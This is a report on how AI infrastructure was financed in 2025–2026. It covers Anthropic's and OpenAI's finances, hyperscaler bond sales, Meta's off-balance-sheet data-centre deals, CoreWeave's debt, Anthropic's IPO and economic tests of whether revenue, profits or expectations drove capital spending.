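Excluding compute and the donation charges, Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were equivalent to about $23 billion a year. If they stayed at that level, the company would need $139 billion of revenue a year between late 2027 and 2030 to cover them and its compute commitments, about twice its annualized third-quarter revenue. The actual requirement would be higher, because partner fees rise with sales and the company will probably hire more people.

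Anthropic could plausibly double its revenue, which grew 47% in a single quarter. Even at 15% a quarter, revenue would double by the end of 2027, around the time the larger bills start. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would be short by about $71 billion a year. Its $132 billion of cash and short-term investments would cover that for less than two years, not counting the proceeds of the share sale it completed in November (Anthropic, 2026). Its position is tighter than the average cost of its cloud contracts suggests, because it must also pay for chip leases and much of the spending comes early.

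Kahn points out that Anthropic's customers can leave far more easily than Anthropic can. Its recent growth came largely from customers using more. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, so customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much, and they could cut back just as quickly.

Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue, or about $1.7–2.3 billion in the first nine months, came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint's article suggests that these customers probably include other labs that were training their own models on Claude's answers. Stopping them would cost Anthropic revenue, but letting them continue may help its competitors train their models.

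### OpenAI's revenue and cash needs

OpenAI's figures are less reliable than Anthropic's because it has not published a prospectus. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to capefearadvisors. OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion covered 38% of its $34 billion in costs. It paid close to half of the $34 billion to Microsoft, which is more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

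Anthropic did no better than OpenAI in 2025. Its revenue of $2.5 billion in the first nine months covered about 33% of its operating costs. A year later, revenue covered 96%. The gap between the two labs in 2026 therefore comes from Anthropic's very fast recent growth, and could narrow just as fast if OpenAI's sales accelerated or Anthropic's slowed.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 but still expected to use up more cash that year than it took in from customers. In October it told investors that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A month later, annualized revenue was reportedly still about $50 billion, so OpenAI looks unlikely to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

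OpenAI also told investors that it had cut the prices of its cheaper models, that usage had risen as a result, and that it might cut prices again. If OpenAI halves a price, usage has to double to bring in the same revenue, and serving that usage takes about twice as much compute unless the models become more efficient.

In July, OpenAI projected that it would use up $278 billion of cash by 2030, but that figure is very sensitive to sales. If revenue grew steadily between the published forecasts, it would total about $735 billion from 2027 to 2030. If revenue fell 20% short of that total, OpenAI would lose $147 billion in sales, and if it could not reduce its costs, its cash use would rise to about $425 billion.

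OpenAI could probably save some of that by serving fewer customers and, where its contracts allow, delaying new capacity.

### Does revenue follow compute?

In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, argued that the company's revenue had tracked its compute. She gave these figures, with revenue as an annualized rate:

| Year | Computing capacity, in gigawatts | Annualized revenue, in billions of dollars |
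|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | more than 20 |

OpenAI's compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, and its annualized revenue stayed at about $10 billion per gigawatt. Friar thought that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster.

That may be true, but the table would look the same under several different explanations:

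- **Servers limited sales.** Customers wanted more than OpenAI could supply, so each new gigawatt brought in another $10 billion. Training on the extra compute may also have produced better models that attracted more customers.
- **Sales determined how many servers OpenAI bought.** Growing revenue gave OpenAI money to spend and helped it persuade investors and suppliers to provide more. An extra gigawatt without extra demand would have sat idle.
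- **OpenAI forecast its sales well.** It expected revenue to triple and ordered capacity to match. Revenue and capacity then grew together because both matched the forecast.

Three yearly observations cannot distinguish between these explanations, because any two quantities that triple every year will appear to move together. Friar also had a reason to favour the first explanation, since OpenAI was asking investors to pay for much more compute.

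The lead time rules out the simplest version of the second explanation. OpenAI had to order most of the capacity it used in 2025 before it made that year's sales, so those sales could not have caused the orders. Its 2023 and 2024 sales could have influenced the orders, but at $2–6 billion a year, those sales were too small to pay for everything that followed.

Revenue does not have to track compute closely, as Anthropic's accounts show. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, its revenue rose by 144% and its compute spending by 64%. In the third quarter, compute spending rose by 78% and revenue by only 47%. Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity here because the short-term compute was more expensive. Over the five quarters to mid-2026, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose fivefold, while OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt had hardly changed in two years.

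The same accounts contain evidence for causation in both directions. Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute in the third quarter partly because customers wanted more than it could serve. Without those servers it would probably have had to turn customers away, so the compute also brought in revenue. Anthropic had also used compute earlier to train the models those customers wanted to buy.

A better test would use changes in capacity that were unrelated to demand. For example, if a late gas turbine delayed a data centre by six months and OpenAI's sales fell short by $10 billion a year for each missing gigawatt, that would be good evidence that compute limits revenue. If sales carried on as before, OpenAI had more capacity than its customers needed. Outsiders could not run this test on Anthropic from its prospectus, because the company reports its compute in dollars, not gigawatts.

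## Late 2025 to November 2026: borrowing and share sales fill the gap in cash flow

By late 2026, some of the world's most profitable companies were also spending more cash than they took in. Meta's free cash flow was −$2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Amazon's shortfall was much larger. It reported free cash flow of −$42.4 billion for the twelve months to 30 September 2026, compared with $14.8 billion for the twelve months before. Its operating cash flow grew by 29%, to $168.3 billion, but its net spending on property and equipment grew by $94.8 billion. Some press reports put free cash flow at −$33.5 billion, which is probably the figure for the third quarter alone. The twelve-month total had been −$7.6 billion three months earlier, according to advertising.gr's *Amazon* (2026), so it fell by $34.8 billion in one quarter.

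Amazon's free cash flow was −$23.5 billion in the year to June 2022, as IBTimes UK notes, but was positive again by September 2023. A quick recovery looks less likely this time because analysts expect capex to rise substantially again in 2027, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)*.

Amazon's shares were down 6.8% in early trading after the results, probably in part because of its spending, though earnings per share and advertising sales had also missed forecasts. Amazon could still easily afford its debt. Its quarterly interest expense had more than tripled in a year to $1.7 billion, as reported in Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026), but that was only 6% of its operating income.

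The squeeze on cash flow extended beyond these two companies. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, showed that the combined free cash flow of Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle was falling, and analysts expected it to keep falling. When free cash flow falls, companies can spend their savings, borrow, sell shares or build less.

### What a lender and a shareholder need to believe

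Suppose an AI project costs $100 and has a 20% chance of returning $1,000, but otherwise returns nothing. A shareholder who pays for it gets back $200 on average. A lender who funds it at 7% interest gets $107 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, or about $21 on average. The shareholder and the lender can therefore agree about the project's prospects, yet only the shareholder expects to profit.

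A lender therefore wants contracts that will bring in the money to repay the loan, and collateral to sell if they don't. For a one-year loan, the lender does as well as it would with a safe government bond if:

chance of default = (interest rate − safe rate) ÷ (1 + interest rate − share of loan recovered)

Good collateral lets a lender finance a project that it thinks may well fail. If the safe rate is 4.6% and the loan pays 7.5%, the lender can accept a 2.7% chance of default when default would wipe out the loan. If it could recover 90 cents on the dollar by selling the collateral, it could accept a chance of nearly 17%.

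Shareholders have no collateral, and a failing company pays them last, so they need to believe that profits years from now will be large enough to make up for that risk.

A lender can still depend on optimistic forecasts without making any itself. When a data-centre owner borrows against a contract with OpenAI, the lender gets its money back only if OpenAI can pay, which requires OpenAI's revenue to grow several times over or investors to keep funding it.

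### Hyperscaler bonds

The Bank of England estimated that the hyperscalers were on course to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). By July, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had all sold bonds to help pay for AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Pays 7.5% on $12.5 Billion Data Centre Debt*.

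Bonds still paid for only a minority of capex. Even if the hyperscalers spent all $305 billion from bonds on capex, that would cover about two-fifths of the roughly $740 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were expected to spend, and a smaller share once Oracle's capex is included. Cash from their operations paid for most of the rest.

At first, investors bought the bonds readily. Most hyperscalers had little debt for their size and credit ratings of AA− or higher, so buyers only had to believe that companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet would stay solvent. The five hyperscalers accounted for 3% of outstanding investment-grade dollar bonds (bonds rating agencies consider relatively safe) at the end of 2025, but more than 15% of new ones in the first months of 2026. Barclays expected them to sell $240 billion of such bonds during the year, compared with the $150–170 billion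 of similar debt that the six largest American banks typically sell between them.

The amount hyperscalers needed also kept growing. In December 2025, analysts expected their capex in 2028 to be less than $600 billion. By the following summer, analysts expected more than $1 trillion, according to the Bank of England.

### How Meta financed Hyperion

Some of the borrowing does not appear as debt in the hyperscalers' accounts. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that a separate company would own Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of that company and Meta owns 20%. The buildings, power, cooling and network connections will cost about $27 billion, excluding the servers.

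Perera (2026), in *THE CLOCKS ON ONE BUILDING*, describes the debt and the guarantee in more detail. The arrangement works as follows:

1. Bond investors, including the asset manager PIMCO, lend about $27.3 billion. The borrower repays it gradually until May 2049.
2. The separate company builds the campus, and Meta manages the construction.
3. Meta rents the whole campus from 2029, and its rent repays the lenders.
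4. Meta can leave after four years or renew the lease for up to 20 years in total.
5. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus is worth less than a set amount, Meta pays the difference, provided certain conditions are met. The set amount starts at about $28 billion and declines over time.

Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings and received about $3 billion in cash when the deal closed. Its lease lasts four years, while large data-centre leases normally run for at least ten, according to Bisnow. Few lenders would wait until 2049 for repayment if Meta had committed to only four years of rent, so Meta had to offer the guarantee.

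An example with invented numbers shows who bears the risk. Suppose Meta leaves when the separate company still owes $22 billion and the guaranteed value is $23 billion. The table gives the outcome in billions of dollars.

| Value of the campus | Meta pays | Lenders receive | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 22 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 22 | 1 |
| 5 | 18 | 22 | 1 |

Meta bears almost all of any fall in the campus's value below $23 billion. The lenders lose money only if Meta cannot pay or the conditions for the guarantee are not met. If the conditions were not met, a campus worth $15 billion would leave the lenders $7 billion short. The rating agency S&P concluded that the guarantee would be enough to repay the remaining debt in most plausible cases where Meta left.

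Meta leaves the debt off its balance sheet because it says it does not control the activities that matter most to the separate company's finances, such as finding new tenants and selling the buildings. Perera points out that this judgement about control leaves open whether another tenant could use the campus and what it would be worth without Meta.

The lenders are therefore relying mainly on Meta's advertising profits, so they can expect repayment even if they doubt that AI will ever be profitable. Meta's position is riskier than the short lease suggests, because Meta would be most likely to leave if AI fell short of expectations, which is also when a campus built for AI would be worth the least.

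### Lenders become harder to please

Meta repeated the arrangement in July 2026 for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas, this time with funds managed by BlackRock. Debt of $12.5 billion covered most of the $14 billion cost. Investors ordered only about 1.6 times the debt on offer, according to The Business Times' *BlackRock raises US$12.5 billion of debt for Meta data centre*. Borrowers normally use strong demand to bargain down the interest rate, but BlackRock could not improve on the initial terms.

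The El Paso bonds yielded about 7.5%, 2.875 percentage points more than ten-year American government bonds. They also yielded more than the Hyperion bonds, whose price had fallen to about 96 cents on the dollar. The two deals had much the same structure and tenant, so the difference in yield mostly reflects how many AI bonds investors already owned and how much they had begun to worry about the returns. Demand was weak, but the new bonds gained value when trading began.

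Smaller companies found it harder to borrow. CleanSpark, which was developing another data centre for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Lenders evidently had doubts about CleanSpark even though Meta was its customer.

Meta executives have told bankers that the company might need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars for AI infrastructure, which may soon test investors' patience further.

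### Lending against chips

Most of the debt so far has paid for buildings, which suit lenders who want to be repaid over more than ten years. Chips are a poor match for such loans because they may need replacing after five years. A company that buys chips with a 20-year loan at 7%, repaid in equal annual instalments, will still owe 86% of the loan at that point.

JP Morgan estimates that companies may need more than $2 trillion of funding for AI chips over five years. The Bank of England found mixed evidence about how long those chips stay useful. Shortages have kept old chips in demand, but faster new ones could make them obsolete. AI data centre buildings also carry some risk as collateral, because they can lose value if they cannot support the latest chips.

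CoreWeave deals with this problem by borrowing against contracts as well as equipment. Each of its large equipment loans is secured by agreements with particular customers, according to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). One loan covers up to 90% of costs for contracts reportedly with Microsoft, but only 75% for contracts reportedly with OpenAI. The lenders apparently had more confidence in Microsoft, which could pay from existing profits, than in OpenAI, which depended on growth.

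In November 2026, CoreWeave expected to pay 7–7.5% on a new loan reportedly backed by a contract with Meta, while its own bonds due in 2031 yielded more than 15%. Investors therefore demanded about twice the return when relying on CoreWeave as when relying largely on Meta. The new loan's lenders still depend partly on CoreWeave, because Meta has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing.

### CoreWeave's third quarter

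CoreWeave's sales were growing very fast, but its interest expense was four times its operating income. The table shows its results for the third quarter of 2026 in billions of dollars, as reported by Freedom Bunker, a commentary site sceptical of the company.

| | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.66 |
| Operating income | 0.21 |
| Net interest expense | 0.85 |
| Net loss | 0.71 |
| Cash from operations | 1.98 |
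| Cash spent on property and equipment | 9.44 |
| Debt at the end of the quarter | 46.9 |

CoreWeave's revenue was 168% higher than a year earlier, but its debt had more than tripled, from $14.0 billion. For every $100 of revenue, the company had about $52 of depreciation and $23 of interest.

CoreWeave could still pay its lenders out of current sales, because depreciation doesn't use cash. Before depreciation, interest and some other items, it earned $2.26 billion, or 2.7 times its interest bill. Its shareholders face more uncertainty, because they make money only if the servers keep bringing in revenue after the company has repaid the loans it used to buy them.

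CoreWeave also had $10.6 billion of debt due within a year and $4.1 billion of unrestricted cash. If it stopped building and its operations kept producing cash at the third-quarter rate, it would have about $12 billion after a year, just enough to repay that debt. But it cannot stop building, because it has signed $132.5 billion of contracts for computing, most of which it has yet to provide.

Analysts disagree widely about how much more CoreWeave must raise to fulfil those contracts. The research firm Bernstein estimated $76 billion. Goldman Sachs estimated $22.9 billion if customers paid 20% of the contract value in advance, or $36.7 billion if they did not. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months. As with Oracle's prepayments, some of that money may come from labs that depend on investors' money.

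CoreWeave's good quarter did little to reassure investors. The company beat forecasts for revenue and operating income, and its shares rose as much as 10% after the announcement but lost most of that gain within minutes. The shares had fallen more than 73% from their June 2025 peak.

The price of CoreWeave's bonds gives a rough idea of how worried lenders were. With a safe rate of 4.6% and a recovery of 40 cents on the dollar, a 15% yield compensates a lender for a default risk of about 14% a year. Lenders probably expected a lower risk than that, because they also demand extra interest for holding risky bonds that are hard to sell. Investors may think the contracts are sound but doubt that CoreWeave can keep borrowing long enough to fulfil them.

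### Alphabet sells shares

Alphabet raised just under $85 billion by issuing shares in the second quarter of 2026, more than the $75 billion of capex it had planned for all of 2025. Alphabet does not have to repay this money, and the extra capital makes it easier to borrow later, but existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

Alphabet was profitable enough to survive without selling shares, and it could have built less. By selling them, its managers showed that they wanted to spend more than its profits and a comfortable amount of debt would cover. Investors' high expectations also helped it raise the cash, because a higher share price lets a company raise the same amount by selling a smaller stake.

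The Bank of England expected more hyperscalers to sell shares that year. It thought this could help financial stability by leaving the companies more room to borrow and making them less reliant on any one source of funding. In October, Meta announced a new class of stock it could issue, alongside its spending forecast.

### Anthropic's listing on 19 November

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. It sold another $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. All seven make chips or sell computing, so the private sale resembles the vendor financing of 2025. It is weaker evidence of Anthropic's prospects than the public sale, because these companies also gain if Anthropic buys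 more from them.

Public demand for the shares was strong, despite the lab's uncertain future. Anthropic had planned to charge $70–78 a share but charged more. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, about 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On the same day, worries about AI pushed the main American share indexes to their lowest level in seven months, and shares in the companies that build Anthropic's data centres were also falling.

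There are several reasonable explanations for the contrast:

- Investors may have thought that AI would be valuable but that labs would keep more of the profit than the owners of data centres.
- Anthropic's revenue was growing much faster than Amazon's, so a disappointing year of cash flow mattered less to its value.
- Anthropic was the only frontier lab whose shares the public could buy on their own. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, and Sam Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.
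- Funds that copy a share index have to buy whatever joins it. The analytics firm Intropic expected them to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, whatever they thought of the company.

The last two explanations would make the price a poor guide to what investors as a whole expected. The offering was also only about 5% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value at the offer price, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic investors could set the price for the whole company.

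The price still implies very high expectations. For an investor who paid $83 to earn 10% a year for five years, Anthropic would have to be worth about $2.4 trillion in 2031, assuming it issued no more shares. At 20 times earnings, that requires annual profit of about $121 billion. With a 30% profit margin, Anthropic would need about $400 billion of revenue a year, roughly six times its third-quarter pace. For an investor who bought at the first day's closing price to earn the same return, it would need about $470 billion.

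Anthropic's computing suppliers need to assume much less about its future revenue. If revenue stopped growing, the cash Anthropic held in June would cover the shortfall for less than two years. The $107 billion from the two share sales extends that to more than three years. The new shareholders have in effect taken on some of the risk that suppliers would otherwise bear.

Amodei said he hoped Anthropic would earn an investment-grade credit rating and that he would like to use debt in future.

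### What official bodies made of the borrowing

The Bank of England became more worried during 2026, and in July it called the pace of AI investment unprecedented and warned that risks were building quickly. But it thought the immediate danger was limited, because AI companies had entered the year with fairly little debt. It also found little evidence that their borrowing was making it harder for other companies or governments to raise money.

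Riskier kinds of lending had changed most. AI companies issued 41% of new American high-yield bonds in the first half of 2026, excluding those that replaced old debt, although they had made up only 1% of a leading index of such bonds at the end of 2025. The OECD estimated that AI investment's share of private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks) rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The estimate probably refers to new loans, since AI's share of all outstanding private credit was still low.

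The Bank's staff also modelled a collapse in expectations. In their scenario, American share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points, and British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. The higher cost of borrowing causes about 50% of the effect, and the fall in share prices causes 36%. This supports the Bank's view that AI spending becomes more dangerous to the wider economy as debt replaces companies' own cash. The Bank expected British banks to cope because they had already passed tests at least as severe.

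In its November report, the Bank said the financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). It put the hyperscalers' debt and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion (Business Standard, *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*). That total is not comparable with the $305 billion of bonds, because it includes promises to pay for leases and other purchases over many years. The Bank warned that these arrangements could come under strain if companies lowered their forecasts of AI revenue.

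Some private credit funds had already become more selective about which data centres they would finance. Major share indexes had also fallen by about 4–6% over three months, but damage to other markets had so far been limited, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports that the Bank also thought AI borrowing might be large enough to push up real interest rates worldwide. This makes it harder to use bond yields to measure belief in transformative AI. Long-term rates could rise because a few companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, even if most bond investors expect ordinary economic growth.

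## Testing whether revenue, other profits or expectations drove the spending

Lenders and shareholders supplied more of the money in 2026, but managers still decided to spend it. One way to find out why is to work out how companies would have behaved if their spending had depended only on AI revenue, only on profits from other businesses, or only on expected returns.

| Only driver | Timing | Who spends most | Response to news |
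|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue already earned | Spending rises after AI sales do | Companies with the largest AI sales | Weak AI sales lead to cuts, however promising the technology looks |
| Profits from other businesses | Spending rises and falls with the company's total cash flow | The richest companies | A bad year for advertising or retail leads to cuts |
| Expected returns | Spending rises before AI sales do | Companies with the most optimistic managers or investors | News about AI's future changes spending even if current sales stay the same |

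Companies invest for a mix of these reasons, so it is easier to show from the evidence that one of them doesn't explain all the spending than to measure how much each contributed.

### What economists have found about investment

Economists have long argued about whether companies invest more because they have more cash. In a perfect financial market, cash would not matter, because a company with a good project could always borrow or sell shares at a fair price. In practice, outsiders know less about a project than managers do, so they charge extra to fund it. A company short of cash may therefore skip projects that would have been profitable.

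Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, looked for this effect in 422 American manufacturers between 1970 and 1984. They sorted the companies by dividends, because a company that keeps nearly all its profit may have no other cheap source of money. For each group they estimated:

investment = *a* × Q + *b* × cash flow

Investment and cash flow are both measured relative to the company's existing capital. Q is the ratio of the company's market value to the cost of replacing its capital, and it stands in for investors' view of the company's prospects. *b* is the extra investment that goes with an extra dollar of cash flow when Q stays the same.

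*b* was 46 cents for the 49 companies with the lowest dividends and 23 cents for the 334 with the highest. When the economists also controlled for sales, the estimates fell to 29 and 9 cents, so rising sales explained part of the link but not the gap between the groups. They concluded that a lack of cheap outside money had held the low-dividend companies back.

In *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, Kaplan and Zingales (1997) used the annual reports of the same 49 companies to judge, year by year, whether each could have invested more. In 85% of cases the company could have, often by a lot. The companies with the most financial freedom had the strongest link between cash flow and investment. Investment by companies with healthy profits relative to their interest payments in every year was about twice as sensitive to cash flow as investment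 by the rest.

A simple version of their model shows how this can happen. A company keeps investing until the return on the last dollar equals its cost. Suppose each extra dollar of investment lowers the return by *f*, and each extra dollar of outside money raises its cost by *c*. If the company then receives one more dollar of cash, its investment rises by:

*c* ÷ (*c* + *f*)

If *c* and *f* are equal, an extra dollar raises investment by 50 cents. A poorer company may be funding only its few best projects, where returns fall steeply from one project to the next. If *f* is three times *c*, its investment rises by only 25 cents, because it uses most of the dollar to replace expensive outside money.

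A link between cash flow and capex at Amazon or Meta would therefore not show that a lack of cash was limiting either company's spending, let alone that having cash was why it built data centres.

### Asking finance chiefs what they expect

*Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) measured expectations directly instead of inferring them from share prices. It used a quarterly Duke University survey that asks the chief financial officers of American companies how much they expect earnings and capital spending to change over the next 12 months.

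In the national figures for 1998 to 2012, each extra percentage point of expected earnings growth was associated with about 0.6 points more growth in planned investment and about 0.6 points more growth in actual investment over the following year. Past cash flow usually added little to predictions of investment plans that already accounted for expectations.

A finance chief who plans to invest heavily may expect higher earnings as a result, so investment plans could be raising expectations rather than the reverse. But finance chiefs' optimism about the whole American economy was also linked to investment, and one company's plans can hardly explain that optimism.

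This is good evidence that expectations matter in general, but the survey measured expected earnings one year ahead, while AI companies are building for sales several years away. The study also left out companies that had lost money over the previous year, which would exclude OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

The older estimates still give a rough check on how much of the boom cash flow could explain. In the year to September 2026, Amazon's operating cash flow grew by about $38 billion and its net capex by $95 billion, or $2.50 for each extra dollar of cash. In the third quarter, Meta's operating cash flow was $2.8 billion higher than a year earlier and its capex $15.5 billion higher, or about $5.50 for each extra dollar. Even the low-dividend manufacturers in the older estimates invested only 46 cents per extra dollar. At that rate, Amazon's capex would have grown by about $17 billion.

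The comparison is loose because the manufacturers were much smaller and operated in a different era. But the difference is so large that growing profits elsewhere are very unlikely to explain most of the increase.

### How long AI revenue took to catch up

Another test is to find, for each year's spending, the later year in which AI revenue first matched it. This measures only how far ahead of sales the companies were spending, not when they broke even.

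Not all capex is for AI, so the table also shows the increase in capex since 2023 as a rough measure of the AI part. All amounts are in billions of dollars and cover Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta.

| Year | Capex | Rise since 2023 | AI revenue first matched total capex | AI revenue first matched the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 151 | – | 2026, roughly | – |
| 2024 | 246 | 95 | Not by 2026 | 2026 |
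| 2025 | about 380 | about 229 | Not by 2026 | Not by 2026 |
| 2026 | about 740 | about 589 | Not by 2026 | Not by 2026 |

Estimated AI revenue for 2026 is $150–160 billion. This is the sum of about $53 billion for Anthropic if it keeps up its October pace, $35 billion for OpenAI if it meets its forecast, and Dubach's estimate of $63–73 billion for other vendors. The total may count some sales twice, though Dubach's estimate was deliberately low. In 2025, the two labs' combined revenue was less than $18 billion. Even adding all of Dubach's estimate, which dates from May 2026, would bring that to only $81–90 billion.

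Other estimates of AI capex do not change the result. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that most forecasts put large technology companies' AI capex at $300–350 billion for 2025. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that about 75% of more than $700 billion in planned capex for 2026 was for AI, or at least $525 billion. Both figures are well above any plausible estimate of AI revenue so far.

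Revenue therefore took two or three years to match the early spending. If it doubled every year from now on, it would match 2025's capex in 2028 and 2026's in 2029.

This shows that companies did not wait for AI revenue and then spend it. The same is true of Anthropic, for which much better accounts are available. Its compute bill for 2025 was about 19 times its 2024 revenue, and its bill for the first nine months of 2026 was about four times its 2025 revenue.

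### What four yearly figures cannot show

The timing test provides much less evidence about why companies spent ahead of revenue. Because of the lead time, even a company that built only to meet existing orders would spend before receiving the revenue.

The length of the lag does not identify the cause either. If spending is some multiple of current revenue, and revenue grows by the same factor each year, then:

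lag in years = log(multiple) ÷ log(growth factor)

A company that spends five times its current AI revenue has to wait about 1.5 years for revenue to reach that amount if revenue triples every year, or 2.3 years if it doubles. Its managers might have spent that much because they believed in AGI, because customers were waiting, or because a rival had done the same.

Four annual data points are also too few for statistical analysis. Capex, AI revenue, advertising profits and enthusiasm for AI all rose from 2023 to 2026, so each would appear to explain the others. The spending of 2025 and 2026, by far the largest part of the total, has no measured lag yet.

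### Companies without revenue, and companies with cash

Comparing companies helps because AI revenue, other profits and optimism did not always go together.

| Company | AI revenue at the time | Profits from other businesses | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | None | None | Raised about $3 billion by April 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | None | None | Raised about $2 billion in mid-2025 |
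| Meta | Little from direct sales | Very large | Forecast $135–145 billion of capex for 2026 |
| Apple | Little from direct sales | Very large | Spent about $13 billion on capex in the year to September 2025 |

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, reportedly reached a valuation of $32 billion without a product. The lab said it would not sell one until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors valued Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, at about $12 billion before it had released anything.

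These companies had no sales or other profits to spend, so their investors must have been paying for something they expected. That might have been superintelligence, or the sale of the company to a larger rival that wanted its researchers. The investors could also see how fast OpenAI's revenue was growing. These cases show that expectations can be enough to attract investment, but not that they drove most of the spending, because $5 billion is less than 1% of the four large companies' capex for 2026.

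Meta is a better test because it spent so much. Microsoft and Google can sell spare capacity through their cloud businesses, but Meta had no similar way to sell its own when it made its plans. Meta's forecast for 2026 was about twice what it had expected to spend in 2025, while Amazon's was about 1.7 times its 2025 spending. If direct AI sales had driven capex, Meta's should have grown more slowly than Amazon's.

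In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta was "seeing the returns in the core business", according to The Spokesman-Review, and that this gave the company confidence to invest more. Better advertising is a real return, but Meta was already getting it at 2025 levels of spending. To double that spending, its managers had to expect further gains.

Investors were less convinced, and Meta's shares fell by as much as 14% the next day. Meta could carry on because its advertising profits paid for most of the spending. Those profits had already been covering losses at Reality Labs, its division for smart glasses and other wearable devices, which lost $4.4 billion on revenue of $470 million in that quarter. A company with large profits can act on its managers' expectations even when its shareholders disagree, whereas a lab such as Thinking Machines has to persuade investors first.

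Unlike its peers, Apple used most of its cash to buy back its own shares. It took in more than $110 billion from its operations in the year to September 2025, and spent about $90 billion of that on buybacks and about a ninth on capex. Yu and colleagues graded companies' AI adoption from their annual filings, and from 2023 Apple was the only one of the seven largest American technology companies that did not get the top score.

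Apple had the spare cash to be among the biggest builders of AI data centres but held back, so spare cash alone was not enough to cause the building boom. Its managers may still have expected AI to be valuable without expecting to profit from owning the data centres, because Apple makes most of its money from devices and can rent AI from other companies.

### The case that customers were already waiting

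The best argument that realized demand drove the spending is that companies kept running out of capacity. In October 2025, just after Microsoft had spent a record $34.9 billion in one quarter, an analyst asked Amy Hood whether AI was in a bubble. She acknowledged in her answer that Microsoft was not catching up with demand. On this account, Microsoft was building for customers it was already turning away, and did not need a theory about AGI to justify the spending.

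Cloud sales support the view that customers wanted more computing than they had. Google's cloud revenue grew 34% year over year in the third quarter of 2025. Growth rose to 63% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*, and to 82% in the second. Microsoft's Azure grew 40% in the year to the first quarter and 48% in the year to the third. If customers had already had all the computing they wanted, adding servers would not have made sales grow faster.

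Other evidence also suggests that the industry had not overbuilt by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic paid a premium for $5.0 billion of compute at short notice that quarter, and other companies offered Meta more for its capacity than Meta had paid for it.

Shortages of parts are much weaker evidence of demand from final customers. The chief executive of Samsung, which makes memory chips, expected the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027. But the companies buying that memory are mostly building data centres, so the shortage reflects how much they wanted to build, which might be more than final customers want.

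Some cloud demand also came from labs spending investors' money. Grogan points out that Anthropic pays Amazon for its Trainium chips as well as for cloud services. But Anthropic's spending cannot account for all of AWS's growth. AWS's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $37.6 billion, up about $8.2 billion from a year earlier. Anthropic spent $3.4 billion on compute in total that quarter. Even if all of that went to AWS, and Anthropic had spent nothing there a year earlier, it would account for only about two-fifths of the increase. OpenAI, which had also agreed to buy from AWS, might account for some of the rest.

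A shortage today justifies a data centre that opens in two years only if the shortage lasts. When Hood spoke, Microsoft could use the customers it was turning away as evidence about demand in 2027, but it still had to guess how many would be waiting by then and what they would pay. A shortage also depends on the price. Running OpenAI's models in 2024 cost more than the company's known revenue, and customers who queue for a service sold at a loss might leave if they had to pay its full cost.

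Realized demand therefore explains spending in 2025 and 2026 much better than spending in 2023, when reported AI sales were tiny. It also explains why companies kept raising their plans. But they ordered far more than their current customers were paying for, and they based the rest of their orders on a forecast.

### How companies responded to news

The hyperscalers' decision to keep spending after the DeepSeek shock does not show whether expectations drove their investment. Their managers said they expected cheaper AI to increase demand, but the companies might also have been slow to cancel orders they had already placed.

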